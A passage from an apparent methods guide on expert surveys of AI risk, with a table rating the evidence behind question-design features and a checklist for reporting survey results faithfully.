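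| Numbers in place of words such as "likely" | Good evidence that experts read the words differently |
| One claim per item | Strong logical case; experiments on measurement quality conflict |
| Several severity thresholds | Follows from probability theory; experiments show that their order and number can affect answers |
| Two events plus their total | Follows from theory; untested for AI risk |
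| A grid of dated capabilities | Surveys already use similar items; no direct comparison with bundled scenarios |
| Separate boxes for "can't answer" and "reject the question" | Experts have asked for ways to opt out; effect on AI risk figures unknown |
| Prompts about inconsistent answers | Follow-up by email changed medians very little; instant prompts untested here |
| Discussion followed by second answers | Usually improves group judgements on questions with known answers |
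| Performance weights | Usually help on questions with known answers; untested for distant AI risks |
| Clarity test, practice question, bridge between wordings | Established practice or simple logic; little direct evidence of better answers |

### Checklist for reporting a result

1. Print the full question and its answer options beside the figure, or one click away.
2. State who answered, when, how many there were, and what share of those invited they represent.
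3. Say whether the figure is a share of people or a probability.
4. Keep every "and" and "or" from the question.
5. Keep the date, the cause and the severity threshold. For example, write "at least 10 million deaths by 2050", not "catastrophe".
6. Keep the condition. If respondents assumed that AGI will exist, begin the sentence with "If AGI exists".
7. Keep the question's own terms, and don't turn "plausible" or "worrying" into "likely".
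8. Show the spread. Give the median and the mean, along with the shares who answered 0%, 1% or less, and 10% or more.
9. Report how many people rejected the question, couldn't answer it, or gave inconsistent answers, and say whether the percentages include them.
10. Add up options only if each person could choose just one, and show them separately as well.
11. Don't combine risks that respondents judged separately. The Delphi experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of catastrophic outcomes, but the team warns that this doesn't measure the chance of at least one catastrophe.
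12. If random groups saw different wordings, give all the results. "5% or 10%, depending on the wording" tells readers more than either number.
13. Mark any change of wording on a trend chart, and leave a gap in the line.
14. Read the headline next to the question. If someone could have given the reported answer and still reject the headline, change the headline.
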